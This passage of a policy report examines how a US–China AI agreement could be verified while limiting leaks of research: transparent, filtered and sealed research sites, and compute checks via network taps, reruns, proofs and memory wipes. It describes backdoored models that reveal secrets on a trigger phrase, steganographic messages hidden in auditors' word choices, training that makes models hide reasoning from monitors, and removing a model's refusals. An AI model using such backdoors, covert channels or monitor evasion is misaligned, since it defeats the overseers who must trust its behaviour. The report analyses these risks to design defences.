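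Even if the weights stayed secure, a rival could reproduce much of the models' ability through distillation, by training its own model on their chains of thought, which anyone could request from the database. At four bytes a token, transferring the data that Epoch AI thinks would be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 could take less than five hours. A hidden project could get such data without stealing anything, but it would need its own chips to use it.

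An egress limit also barely slows the release of short secrets, such as a customer's conversation, a training setting or instructions for making a pathogen. Protecting them depends on sorting every file correctly before anyone requests it. At full capacity, nearly 29 million pages of 500 words could leave each day. If one in a million of those pages were harmful and had been missorted, about 29 harmful pages a day would enter a database that anyone in the world can copy.

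Planned Obsolescence describes customers' data as hidden from researchers as well as the public, which would put it in the opaque database. But the guards bring some of the customers' logs to the campus so that safety researchers can access them. Either the researchers would have to study the logs through software that returned only general findings, or the site would need a fourth database that a few selected people could read.

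Hazardous biology is probably the worst fit for a public log. Pandemic-related work done with AI would reach the campus in the high-risk logs, and researchers there would produce more dangerous text when testing whether a model could help make a weapon. An outside buyer could also train an unfinished model further so that it no longer refused dangerous requests, then ask it how to make a pathogen. Without a reliable filter on everything that left the site, the system would publish the answer.

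The site could withhold such material, or show it only to vetted specialists. But every exception gives companies a way to hide violations. A company could label forbidden research as dangerous biology, or use data in the opaque database to train a model to be secretly loyal to someone. Auditors could not open the database's files to check, because the rule against human readers applies to them too. They would have to test the data with software that both governments trusted, or persuade the designers to relax the rule.

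Nobody has run a research campus like this, and the auction, the sorting of files and public experiments beside secret weights are all untried in this setting. Egress limits are in use and researchers have tested checks on model output, but Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* still lists security and integration among the open problems for devices that copy a datacentre's traffic to a verifier. Without waiting for a treaty, a single company could test much of this by running a small research cluster under these rules, putting a large worthless file in the opaque database, and paying outsiders to try to steal it.

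## Research kept partly or wholly secret

On a public research campus, one misclassified file could reveal a dangerous method to the whole world. The AI Futures Project also describes two more secretive designs, filtered transparency and the sealed programme, in which the research stays on a guarded site and auditors from both states read it there. Researchers and auditors can go home under filtered transparency but not under the sealed programme.

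### Filtered transparency

Under filtered transparency, a guarded boundary surrounds both the chips and the people who use them. Researchers would have to come to the site because they could not log in remotely. American and Chinese auditors would work there too, with enough access to verify compliance and judge safety. The access they need depends on the rule. Records of what the chips did might be enough to confirm that a training run stayed under a ceiling, but to judge a safety case, auditors would also need the code, the test results and the right to question staff.

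Three things may leave the site:

- *Weights.* Finished models go to the inference datacentres that serve customers. This channel has to be much faster than the one for reports, because the files are so large.
- *Reports.* The auditors describe the models' current capabilities and any features of their design that matter for safety. Both sides must approve a report before it leaves, and the public may get a redacted version.
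- *People.* Researchers come and go. The AI Futures Project expects most leaked insights to leave this way.

Nothing restricts what comes in. Researchers on the site could read everything published outside, while outsiders could read almost nothing of theirs.

Customers would still have access to frontier models, so rivals could still distil them. Toner (2026), who leads a Georgetown University research centre, cited reports of such "distillation attacks" when testifying to a US Senate committee about Chinese theft of American technology.

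The main drawback of filtering is that only people inside the boundary can examine the research behind a safety case. If they all share a mistaken assumption, nobody else can notice it.

### How redaction changes the arrangement

Suppose the auditors learn that a company has found a way for a model to keep learning after release. They could describe this in more or less detail:

| Redaction | Content of the report | What an outsider could do with it |
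|---|---|---|
| Almost none | The method, with code and test results | Repeat the experiment, dispute the safety case, or copy the method |
| Moderate | A model now keeps learning after release, so earlier tests no longer predict its behaviour | Argue about the risk, or start looking for a similar method |
| Heavy | A new capability has weakened one model's safety case | Ask for a pause without knowing what the problem is |
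| Almost total | The site is complying with the agreement | Trust the auditors or not |

Depending on how much of the reports is redacted, the arrangement could range from almost total research transparency to leaving the public about as uninformed as a sealed programme would. But even a site that published nothing would leak more than a sealed one, because its researchers would still go home knowing the method.

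The moderate version also lets rivals learn that the goal is achievable, and OpenAI's competitors needed little more than that to build their own reasoning models.

Under joint approval, a government whose laboratory had broken the agreement could refuse to approve the report. The agreement would therefore need a rule for refusals. For example, it might always let auditors report that a breach had occurred and how large it was, with the method blacked out.

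Negotiators could also agree to release each full report after a year or two. Outside experts could then find old mistakes, though too late to stop a training run. Because publication cannot be undone, a delay also gives governments more time to decide whether to release a report.

The auditors also need some secrecy. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of companies' AI systems, argues that it is hard to fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators lack privacy from the company. A host that could see which files the auditors opened would know what they suspected. But if the auditors could send encrypted notes home, the host could not tell whether the notes contained its methods. A workable compromise might be to let auditors keep private notes on site but have both sides read everything that leaves.

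### What the auditors take home

The AI Futures Project thinks that people who regularly enter and leave such a site will almost certainly report most of the algorithms to their governments. Filtering would then hide the research from the public, smaller states and criminals, but much less from the United States and China, the two governments best able to run a large hidden project. Filtering would also shut out independent experts who might catch mistakes.

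Some of the standard defences against spies would interfere with the audit. If a host divided its research into compartments, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, an auditor who saw only the training data could not judge whether the finished model was safe. RAND's fourth level of security also includes "canary traps", in which an organisation plants false details to see who leaks them. An auditor who knew the host was allowed to do this would have little reason to believe its records.

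### Why a sealed programme keeps people inside

In a sealed programme, researchers and auditors live on the site and may not leave or send information out, though finished weights still go to the inference datacentres. The rule is this harsh because people can memorise many of the most valuable insights, and neither filtering nor a search at the gate can stop them from leaving with what they remember.

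The American atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos was guarded, but its staff could leave. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs met a Soviet courier in nearby Santa Fe and handed over a description of the plutonium bomb.

A sealed programme would be stricter than even RAND's highest security level, which includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters but does not forbid everyone to leave. New people could join, but they would have to stay for as long as their knowledge was valuable. If researchers signed up for only two years, everything they knew could leak once they left. Under an agreement that slowed research, two-year-old methods might still be close to the best available. The site would also need a plan for medical emergencies and for researchers with a dying parent. The best researchers, who have many other offers, might refuse to come.

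The site would also be hard to build. In April 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report warning that spies could steal or watch models in today's top AI datacentres. According to the report, even the most advanced sites under construction were probably vulnerable, and some might be impossible to fix once built. A sealed programme might therefore need new buildings before it could start.

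Even if everyone stayed on the site, the models would still leave it, and they could carry secrets out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that someone could poison training data so that a model reveals insights when a user triggers it. For example, a spy on the site could train a model to output a secret method in response to an odd phrase, which an accomplice with an ordinary customer account could then type. Auditors would struggle to find the trigger because the model would behave normally until someone used it.

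### Why even reports become a risk

The AI Futures Project worries that someone could hide model weights in the auditors' reports using *steganography*, which means concealing one message inside another. Insights seem to be at greater risk than weights, because weights take up so much more space. Even if every byte of a 60-kilobyte report were stolen data, a thief would need nearly 17 million such reports to copy a one-terabyte model. Only reports with large attachments could carry weights at a useful rate.

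An insight needs far less room. Suppose a dishonest auditor hides one bit in every ten words of a 10,000-word report, for example by choosing "large" for a one and "big" for a zero. The report would carry 1,000 hidden bits, or about 20 words of plain text, which is enough for a useful hint. A month of daily reports could carry about 600 words, enough to describe many training methods.

The host could have someone else rewrite each report to remove any code hidden in the wording. But an auditor could also send a message through the choice of which facts to include, and the host could not remove that without changing the findings. A programme that confines its staff to prevent leaks therefore has to restrict reports almost as tightly.

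### Governments that cannot question their auditors

A government can normally call its inspectors home, ask why they passed a doubtful case, have a second expert review their notes, and replace anyone who seems too friendly with the host. In a sealed programme it could do almost none of this. The AI Futures Project describes the arrangement as something like "handing off trust", because so little information leaves that nobody outside can provide meaningful oversight.

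A very narrow channel would help a little. Each team of auditors could send one of four agreed messages at a fixed hour every week: compliant, in doubt, in breach, or stop the work. Each message would carry two bits, so a year of messages would total 104 bits, about two words of text. This would protect the host's methods very well but, like an inspector's one-word verdict, would not show whether the host had deceived the team.

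A government might test its auditors by sending in a new employee with secret orders to run a small forbidden job, then seeing whether the weekly message changed. This would show whether the auditors could catch that kind of breach, but not how well they could judge a new kind of model, which is harder. The auditors would probably rely on AI models to read the site's records, and those models might come from the companies under inspection.

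Auditors from both states provide some protection, since the two teams have different loyalties and can check each other's work. But if they disagreed about whether a model was safe, they would have no outside party to appeal to. The governments would therefore have to decide in advance who could halt a training run and what would happen if only one team wanted to.

### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project has put rough numbers on the three arrangements:

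| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Share that stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% | About 33% |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% | About 53% |
| Sealed programme | About 14% | About 86% |

These figures are very rough best guesses by people who say they are not security experts and would like specialists to make more detailed forecasts, including of how soon the leaks would happen. Timing matters a lot because a method that leaks after three years may be worth little by then. The figures depend partly on how much progress comes from things that openness would reveal, such as better model designs, and how much from large improvements to datasets.

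Suppose that research on the site made training ten times as efficient, and that the percentages apply on a logarithmic scale, which researchers often use to compare such gains. Someone who relied entirely on leaks could then train about 4.7 times as efficiently as before under full openness, 3 times under filtering and 1.4 times under a sealed programme.

Full openness leaks only about two-thirds because much of what makes a model better is too large to send out or too specialised to reuse. *AI 2040* lists huge libraries of training environments, software designed together with particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale. Sending out a library of 100,000 one-gigabyte environments through a one-megabyte-per-second channel would take more than three years, even if nobody else used the channel. Some datasets and training settings would also be in the database that no human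 may read.

Two online essays support the view that data matters a great deal. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that better data accounts for a large fraction of what people have called algorithmic progress in roughly the past three years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. Its author disclaims any expertise, and neither essay measures what would leak. A dataset may be easier to replace than its size suggests, because if researchers published a short recipe for making it, a rival with good models and enough chips could produce its own.

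Filtering cuts the estimated leak by only 20 percentage points because it stops files much better than it stops what people remember. With or without it, the largest datasets would stay inside and the shortest ideas would get out. Filtering mainly protects material between these extremes, such as long programs, detailed records of failed experiments, and settings too numerous to memorise. Sealing the site cuts the leak by a further 33 points because the short ideas then stay inside too.

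The AI Futures Project concludes that the choice between openness and secrecy depends on whether hidden projects or bad regulation is the greater danger. It prefers openness because it considers bad regulation worse. Its main defence against leaks is to discourage new insights. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors explains that the plan lets compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress, because algorithms spread to hidden projects and compute does not. But the post says that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain. Someone who feared such projects more could accept the same leak estimates and still choose secrecy.

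### A danger that auditors cannot describe

An auditor might discover a small change to training that makes models much better at research and also teaches them to hide their reasoning from monitors. The change might take only one sentence to describe, and the auditor would have to disclose that sentence to convince an outside expert that the danger is real.

Under filtered transparency, the auditor could write that "a training method at this site makes monitoring unreliable". A regulator who wanted to know more would have to ask the company, which might play down the danger to protect its competitive advantage. Or the auditor could go home and explain everything to their own government in private. That government would then have a good reason to act, but it would also have learned the method.

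Outsiders already have trouble judging secret safety work. According to AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, the US government has kept its framework for advanced models and its own evaluations from the public. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the institute, objects that people therefore cannot scrutinise the quality or relevance of the tests that companies must pass.

An auditor who can't explain a danger may still be able to show it. Because information can enter a filtered site freely, outside experts could send in tests for hidden reasoning, and the auditors could run them and return only the scores. This would show that the model misbehaved without revealing how the company had trained it. It would work less well for a danger that had not yet appeared in the model's behaviour, such as a method that was harmless in small models but looked likely to go wrong in larger ones.

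For such cases, the agreement could let auditors stop work without giving a public reason. To discourage abuse, it might allow each team only a few stops a year, each lasting perhaps 30 days. It might also require the team to show its evidence to the other side's auditors on site. If both teams then agreed, the work could stay stopped without either government learning the method.

A split decision would be much harder to resolve. Suppose the American auditors halted a Chinese company's most promising project and the Chinese auditors thought the evidence was weak. The Chinese government would suspect the Americans of trying to hold back a competitor, and the American government could not address that suspicion without disclosing the method. The teams could bring in more experts, but under filtering each new expert might leak the method, and in a sealed programme the experts could not go home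 afterwards.

### Exemptions for military research

Either government might also insist that some military or classified research stay closed to the other side's auditors. Such exemptions are common. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems marketed or used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence.

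These agreements mainly protect people from harmful civilian uses of AI, so they can achieve much of their purpose without covering the armed forces. But in an agreement between rivals, the exempt military work is what each side fears most. If the exemption depended only on purpose, a company could move a forbidden training run into a defence contract, and foreign auditors could not inspect it.

The verifier could still learn from the open research. If military researchers could read all of it, the verifier would know the minimum that they knew. The verifier could also watch for researchers who disappeared from it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, suspected a secret bomb project, and wrote to Stalin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis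 and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most relevant AI research. If 200 of them left the open sites within a few months, the other government would want to know where they had gone, but it would not learn from their departure what they were building.

Nuclear safeguards offer a better model than an exemption based on purpose. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but may not use it in weapons. The state must keep the International Atomic Energy Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but the agency gets no classified knowledge of the military activity.

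An AI agreement could similarly exempt a fixed number of chips and keep the work done on them secret. The number would limit what the exempt site could do. Suppose a forbidden training run needed 100,000 chips for three months. An exempt site with 50,000 chips could finish it in about six months, while one with 2,000 would need more than 12 years. The smaller exemption would leave plenty of time to respond, as long as the host had no other hidden chips.

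That protection would weaken as algorithms improved. If training became three times as efficient each year, a site with 2,000 chips that started two years later could finish the same run in about 17 months. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the number of chips needed for a training run would fall. An exemption for chips would therefore need to get smaller over time, which military planners would probably resist.

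An exemption would be even harder to fit into a halt. Scher and colleagues propose barring each party from developing superintelligence "by any means" and banning concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An unmonitored military site with 2,000 H100s would have 125 times that limit.

Negotiators might get further by exempting military use of AI from inspection while still inspecting military research. Armed forces could run approved models on secret plans and intelligence without revealing their questions or the answers, while all training of new general-purpose models stayed at audited sites. They would still want to train models on classified data, and a small allowance of compute might cover that. But if negotiators put off the question of military sites, they might never settle it, as happened with Russia's military biological sites in the 1990s.

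## Checking compliance without reading the research

Armed forces and companies that refuse to open their research might still accept a limit on what their chips do, because a verifier can check such a limit without reading the research. The datacentre's contents stay confidential, and the verifier gets only enough information to detect when the owner misreports them.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI by Cankaya, contains the most complete design. Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes in it. The design assumes the hardest case, in which each side is a government working with all of its country's companies. The owner may want to break the agreement in secret, and the verifier may want to steal the owner's secrets. Both would want to avoid getting caught, which makes the defence easier because one mistake can expose them. Checking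 a sample of jobs may therefore be enough to deter cheating.

### From a customer's request to a random check

The method relies on *hashes*. A hash is a short string, often 32 bytes long, that a public formula produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. Once the verifier has the hash of a record, the owner cannot swap in a different record later.

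A check on a chatbot's answer would go as follows:

1. *Recording.* A customer's question enters the datacentre through a cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, computes hashes of everything that passes.
2. *Handing over the hashes.* The hashes travel to the verifier through an optical fibre. A simple glass splitter gives the owner an identical copy of the signal, so the owner can confirm that the tap sent only hashes.
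3. *Keeping the record.* The owner stores the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. *Choosing a sample.* Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner must bring the matching data to an isolated room inside its own datacentre.
5. *Rerunning the job.* Machines in the room confirm that the data match the hashes, run the job again and compare the new answer with the recorded one. Software then checks the job against the rules, for example by looking up the model on an approved list.
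6. *Reporting.* The room sends out as little as possible. If nothing is wrong, the report might contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

If the owner cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the owner may have lied about the job or a machine may have made an error. Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection has no false alarms, but real equipment would produce some. Cankaya wants tests to establish how often false alarms occur and an agreed procedure for investigating each one, but does not say what the procedure should be. This gap is serious because an accusation based on a software bug could end the agreement.

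The taps are useful only if all traffic passes through them, so inspectors would also have to watch the cables, the outer fence and everyone who enters the building.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design for the tap. Their device would also remove features of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that both sides help generate. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had made. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

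### How many jobs to check

If a share *p* of all jobs are not what the owner says they are, and the verifier checks *n* jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one false job is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a datacentre runs 10 million jobs a day and the owner has lied about 10,000 of them, or 0.1%. A verifier who checks 3,000 jobs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the owner lied about (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the datacentre ran a billion jobs and the owner lied about the same share, 3,000 checks would still give a 95% chance. The number of checks needed therefore depends on how small a share of false reports the verifier wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the datacentre.

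Rare violations are much harder to find. If only ten of the 10 million jobs were false, the verifier would have a 0.3% chance of finding one with the same 3,000 checks. If the owner did this every day for a year, the verifier would still have only about a 67% chance of finding any of the false jobs.

The formula assumes that the records cover everything the chips did and that checking a false job always exposes it. Most of the unsolved engineering problems concern those two assumptions.

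### Getting the same answer twice

AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Over a long answer, these differences can change a word, so an owner could blame any mismatch on rounding.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the rounding is predictable if the verifier knows details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip was processing together. In experiments, a program that imitates the chips predicted the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip, without changes to the software that ran the model. Cankaya describes the program as a proof of concept that still needs to become much more efficient.

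According to *OVIG* (2026), training is difficult to repeat exactly on systems that developers have tuned for speed. Its method instead compares *gradients*, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the weights, and accepts small differences of the kind that machines produce even when no one is cheating.

*ReplayAudit* (November 2026) is about companies that pay a contractor to train a model further. The contractor seals a record of every training step. The auditor groups the steps by their measurements, picks some at random from each group and reruns them from saved copies of the model. The contractor has to open the saved copies and the training data for those steps. A paying customer could reasonably ask for that, but under an agreement between rivals, the same check would bring part of a secret model and its training data into the isolated room.

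### Whose machine does the rerun

Whoever controls the machine in that room could learn what passes through it or falsify the result. Designers of information barriers for nuclear warheads faced the same problem.

If the verifier supplies the machine, it can be sure which program ran and can apply any rule that software can test. But the owner has to feed its weights, code and customers' messages into hardware that a rival built. Like egress limits, strict limits on what can leave the room protect the weights better than the ideas. A 500-word description of a training method would leak in 24 seconds at one kilobit a second. Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter here and would guard the room much more strictly than the rest of the datacentre.

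If the owner supplies the machine, no rival hardware handles the owner's secrets. The verifier can measure how much data goes in and out and how much computing the machine does, and compare hashes with the record, but cannot read the program. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to use this limited information, based on the idea that inference divides naturally into separate pieces while frontier training does not. To answer a customer, a model needs only its finished weights and that customer's conversation, but each training step builds on all the steps before it. A verifier might therefore be able to rule out a large training run without learning what any of the pieces contained.

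A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted machine. The owner produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular output, and the verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights. However, standard methods require the owner to reveal the model's *architecture*, the arrangement of its parts. That may give away important research, since the transformer was itself a new architecture. A newer method hides everything about the architecture except its approximate size, but so far it works only for an older kind of network.

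| Method | What the verifier can establish | What the owner exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's machine | Which program ran, and whether it met any rule that software can test | Weights, code and customers' data, if the room leaks | A small, heavily guarded cluster |
| Owner's machine | Amounts of data and computing, and whether the hashes match | Little beyond those amounts | A similar cluster, with newer and less tested methods |
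| Zero-knowledge proof | That a certain model produced a certain output | The architecture, with standard methods | Minutes of chip time for each proof |

Cankaya's preferred design would use a room with at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and nothing would leave the room unless their results agreed. The room might need only three racks. Each government would have to trust only its own machines, although the verifier's machines would still handle the owner's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback, if the computation they require falls far enough.

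### What researchers have measured

The taps look affordable. In an earlier study, Cankaya estimated that tapping the cables between a datacentre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the datacentre's construction cost. Tapping the much faster links between chips would cost about 0.2–1.5%, and the verifier would probably have to sample that traffic instead of recording it all. The German stock exchange already uses 60 similar devices to record trading traffic in Frankfurt. But nobody has shown that taps of this kind would withstand attack by a state.

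Zero-knowledge proofs are slow but may be fast enough for sampling. In one test, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, which allows about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya applies this figure to a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the chips only produced proofs, a day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of the requests were false. That could still be almost 5 million requests. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance might take ten times as many chips, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in the tests.

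Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call the burden of existing proofs prohibitive. This does not really contradict Cankaya, because they are concerned with customers who want assurance about the answers they receive, while a treaty verifier needs only a sample. Less burdensome methods are also appearing. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports one that adds less than 1% to the work of producing an answer and about 0.1% for the person checking it, so every answer could come with evidence. It is meant for customers checking that they got the model they paid for, a less demanding setting than a treaty between rivals.

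Even a perfect record of traffic may not reveal work that stays inside the machines. One remedy is to wipe their memory regularly and prove that nothing survived. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a hardware engineering firm's test of this. The owner fills the memory with numbers computed from a secret starting value from the verifier. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows so little time for each answer that the machine must already have the number stored.

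The firm first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote an attached disk and more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of working memory. It then measured speeds on Nvidia H200 hardware and used them to estimate that wiping the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Disks are much slower: a one-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes to fill, so a system with 15 terabytes could take more than 24 hours. The firm corrected its first results, which had left out part of a security requirement. The GB200 figures are still estimates and don't come from tests of the full system.

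An online analysis, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, sets out how good such checks would have to be. Its author would be confident of substantially slowing forbidden training only if at least one of three conditions held:

- proofs accounted for more than 95% of the chips' computation;
- memory wipes took place every few minutes;
- reruns left less than 0.01% of the outgoing channel free for hidden data.

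The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Amodo's wipe takes far too long to repeat every few minutes, though keeping the disks outside the monitored machines might at least avoid the 24-hour delay. The text check described earlier limits hidden data to about 0.5% of the traffic, which would be about 50 times too much.

Larger pilots are under way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes one that combines taps and reruns on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to defeat. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which should make its results more informative than a developer's own demonstration.

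### RAND's six layers

A government could use other checks as well as taps and reruns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. The paper is based on published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it would work | Main drawback |
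|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected log of its own work | Both sides must trust the chip and its supplier |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared jobs account for all the computing | Needs separate trusted machines and unsolved technical work |
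| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Officials question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies and surveillance look for violations | More hostile, and hard for third countries to confirm |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and several together would cover one another's weaknesses. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. The technical layers need much more research and testing before they could withstand a determined state.

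Features built into chips could give the most exact record, but either China would have to trust hardware from an American company or the United States would have to trust hardware from Huawei. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (November 2026) aims to show a customer or auditor which model produced an answer when the model runs in a protected part of a rented computer. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks such protected environments could be a robust way to monitor AI, but doubts whether the security assumptions behind them are acceptable. Cankaya's design does not rely on protected environments.

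### Rules that a machine can check

A verifier can check compliance without reading the research if the rule is exact and the evidence for it passes through the datacentre. Inspectors can count chips. Rerunning a job can show whether it was training or inference, how many calculations it took, and whether the owner used the declared training code and data. Software can check that a datacentre runs only approved models by comparing the hash of each model's weights with a list.

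Someone still has to decide which models go on the list, and Cankaya points out that approving a new model takes judgement, while looking one up is straightforward. Machines in the isolated room could run safety tests and report only the scores, but the two governments would have to agree that the tests measured the right thing. As Baker and colleagues say, proof that a model stayed under a computing limit does not establish that the limit makes anyone safer.

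Rerunning an experiment cannot settle whether a line of research is dangerous. In Plan A's story about continual learning, a rerun would confirm that the experiment happened as the company described it, but the American and Chinese regulators would still disagree about a ban.

Software could do some of the judging. Cankaya describes an experimental AI inspector, built on Anthropic's Claude, that uses measurements such as power use and temperature to judge whether chips are training a model or running one. Another system reads private files and returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This would keep people from reading the research, but it would have the same weakness as a human inspector who can report only one word. No one has shown that such AI inspectors are reliable when the owner is trying to mislead them.

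### A halt to large-scale research

A halt requires the owner to reveal less about its research than the other three arrangements do. If nobody may train large new models, the chips may run only finished ones, and the verifier needs little more than a list of approved models and a sample of jobs to rerun. Nobody has to judge a new safety case or decide whether a training method is dangerous. If the approved models' weights were already public, the reruns would not expose any company's weights, though they would still involve customers' messages.

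MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed text for such a halt. It sets limits on training according to the number of calculations, or FLOP:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

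The ban would begin at about a third of the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. The largest group of chips that could stay outside monitored sites, equal to 16 H100s, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the ban's threshold. Exceptions could allow larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A technical body would monitor the chips with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs. If it could not determine what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Because of this fallback, a halt depends less on unfinished technology than the other arrangements do. More sensitive sites could use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, which might make the rules easier for armed forces to accept.

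The draft requires far more disclosure when training is still allowed. The developer must report all its code and training data before any run in the middle band. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and approve the run in writing. They may not take away data or storage devices, but they would remember what they had read.

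Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information, and that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. The draft requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. The secrets might therefore be safe from third countries but not from the main rival. A stolen training method would be less useful while large training runs were banned, but it could still help a hidden project or give whoever stole it a head start when the halt ended.

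A halt has also become harder to check since the draft appeared. According to the draft, the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone, so focusing on training was enough. Models now do a growing share of AI research, so a list of approved models would have to exclude those that are good at it, or there would have to be some check on how people use them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests software that would screen every request and answer for forbidden research. This might keep the owner's research private, but the software would screen every customer's conversations.

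### Checking researchers instead of chips

Because better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing, Scher and colleagues would restrict research too. Their draft covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. It would ban some of this research and allow the rest under monitoring. Medical, scientific and other specialised work would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

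No machine can confirm that a country's scientists have stopped working on an idea, so the draft relies mainly on people:

- American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working close to them. The researcher's own government could send an observer.
- The technical body would keep track of where such researchers worked.
- Auditors from the two countries would work inside organisations where forbidden research was most likely.
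- Whistleblowers would have secure ways to report violations, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families.

Each country could also face up to 20 challenge inspections a year, with access within 24 hours. But the draft requires the governing council to approve every inspection by consensus, and the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state cannot veto a challenge inspection.

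These measures reveal more about research than the checks on chips do, because a scientist may need to explain how a project works to convince a foreign official that it is harmless. A halt would therefore keep disclosure low only for the part of the agreement that covers computing.

Scher's 2026 paper examines 28 ways to check or support restrictions on research. It rates whistleblowers and intelligence work as probably the most effective against secret projects. One model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher favours AI systems that would read all their code and report only possible violations. The paper also recommends reviewing training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, which might be a sign of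 forbidden research elsewhere.

Making the research a crime would itself discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Governments could also use the powers that enforce the ban to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate science. Scher is uncertain how well states could verify compliance with such restrictions.

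Forbidden research is easier to detect when it needs more people. As long as humans do most of the research, a secret laboratory needs scarce experts, and each one could talk to an inspector or a journalist. Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a project will need only computing power. The verifier would then learn much less from interviews and whistleblowers, and would depend more on finding the chips.

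## What open research would give to hidden projects

A hidden project whose chips the inspectors never found could still read everything that open laboratories published. This is the main security objection to total research transparency, and it runs as follows:

1. Some chips will escape monitoring.
2. Whoever holds those chips can use any published insight.
3. Better methods can make up for a shortage of chips.
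4. Openness therefore arms whoever cheats.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It writes that a fundamentally new method would go straight to any hidden project and that nobody could take it back. The group and its critics disagree mostly about how many chips a government could hide, how much of the progress it could copy, and how far copied methods would take it.

### How many chips could stay hidden

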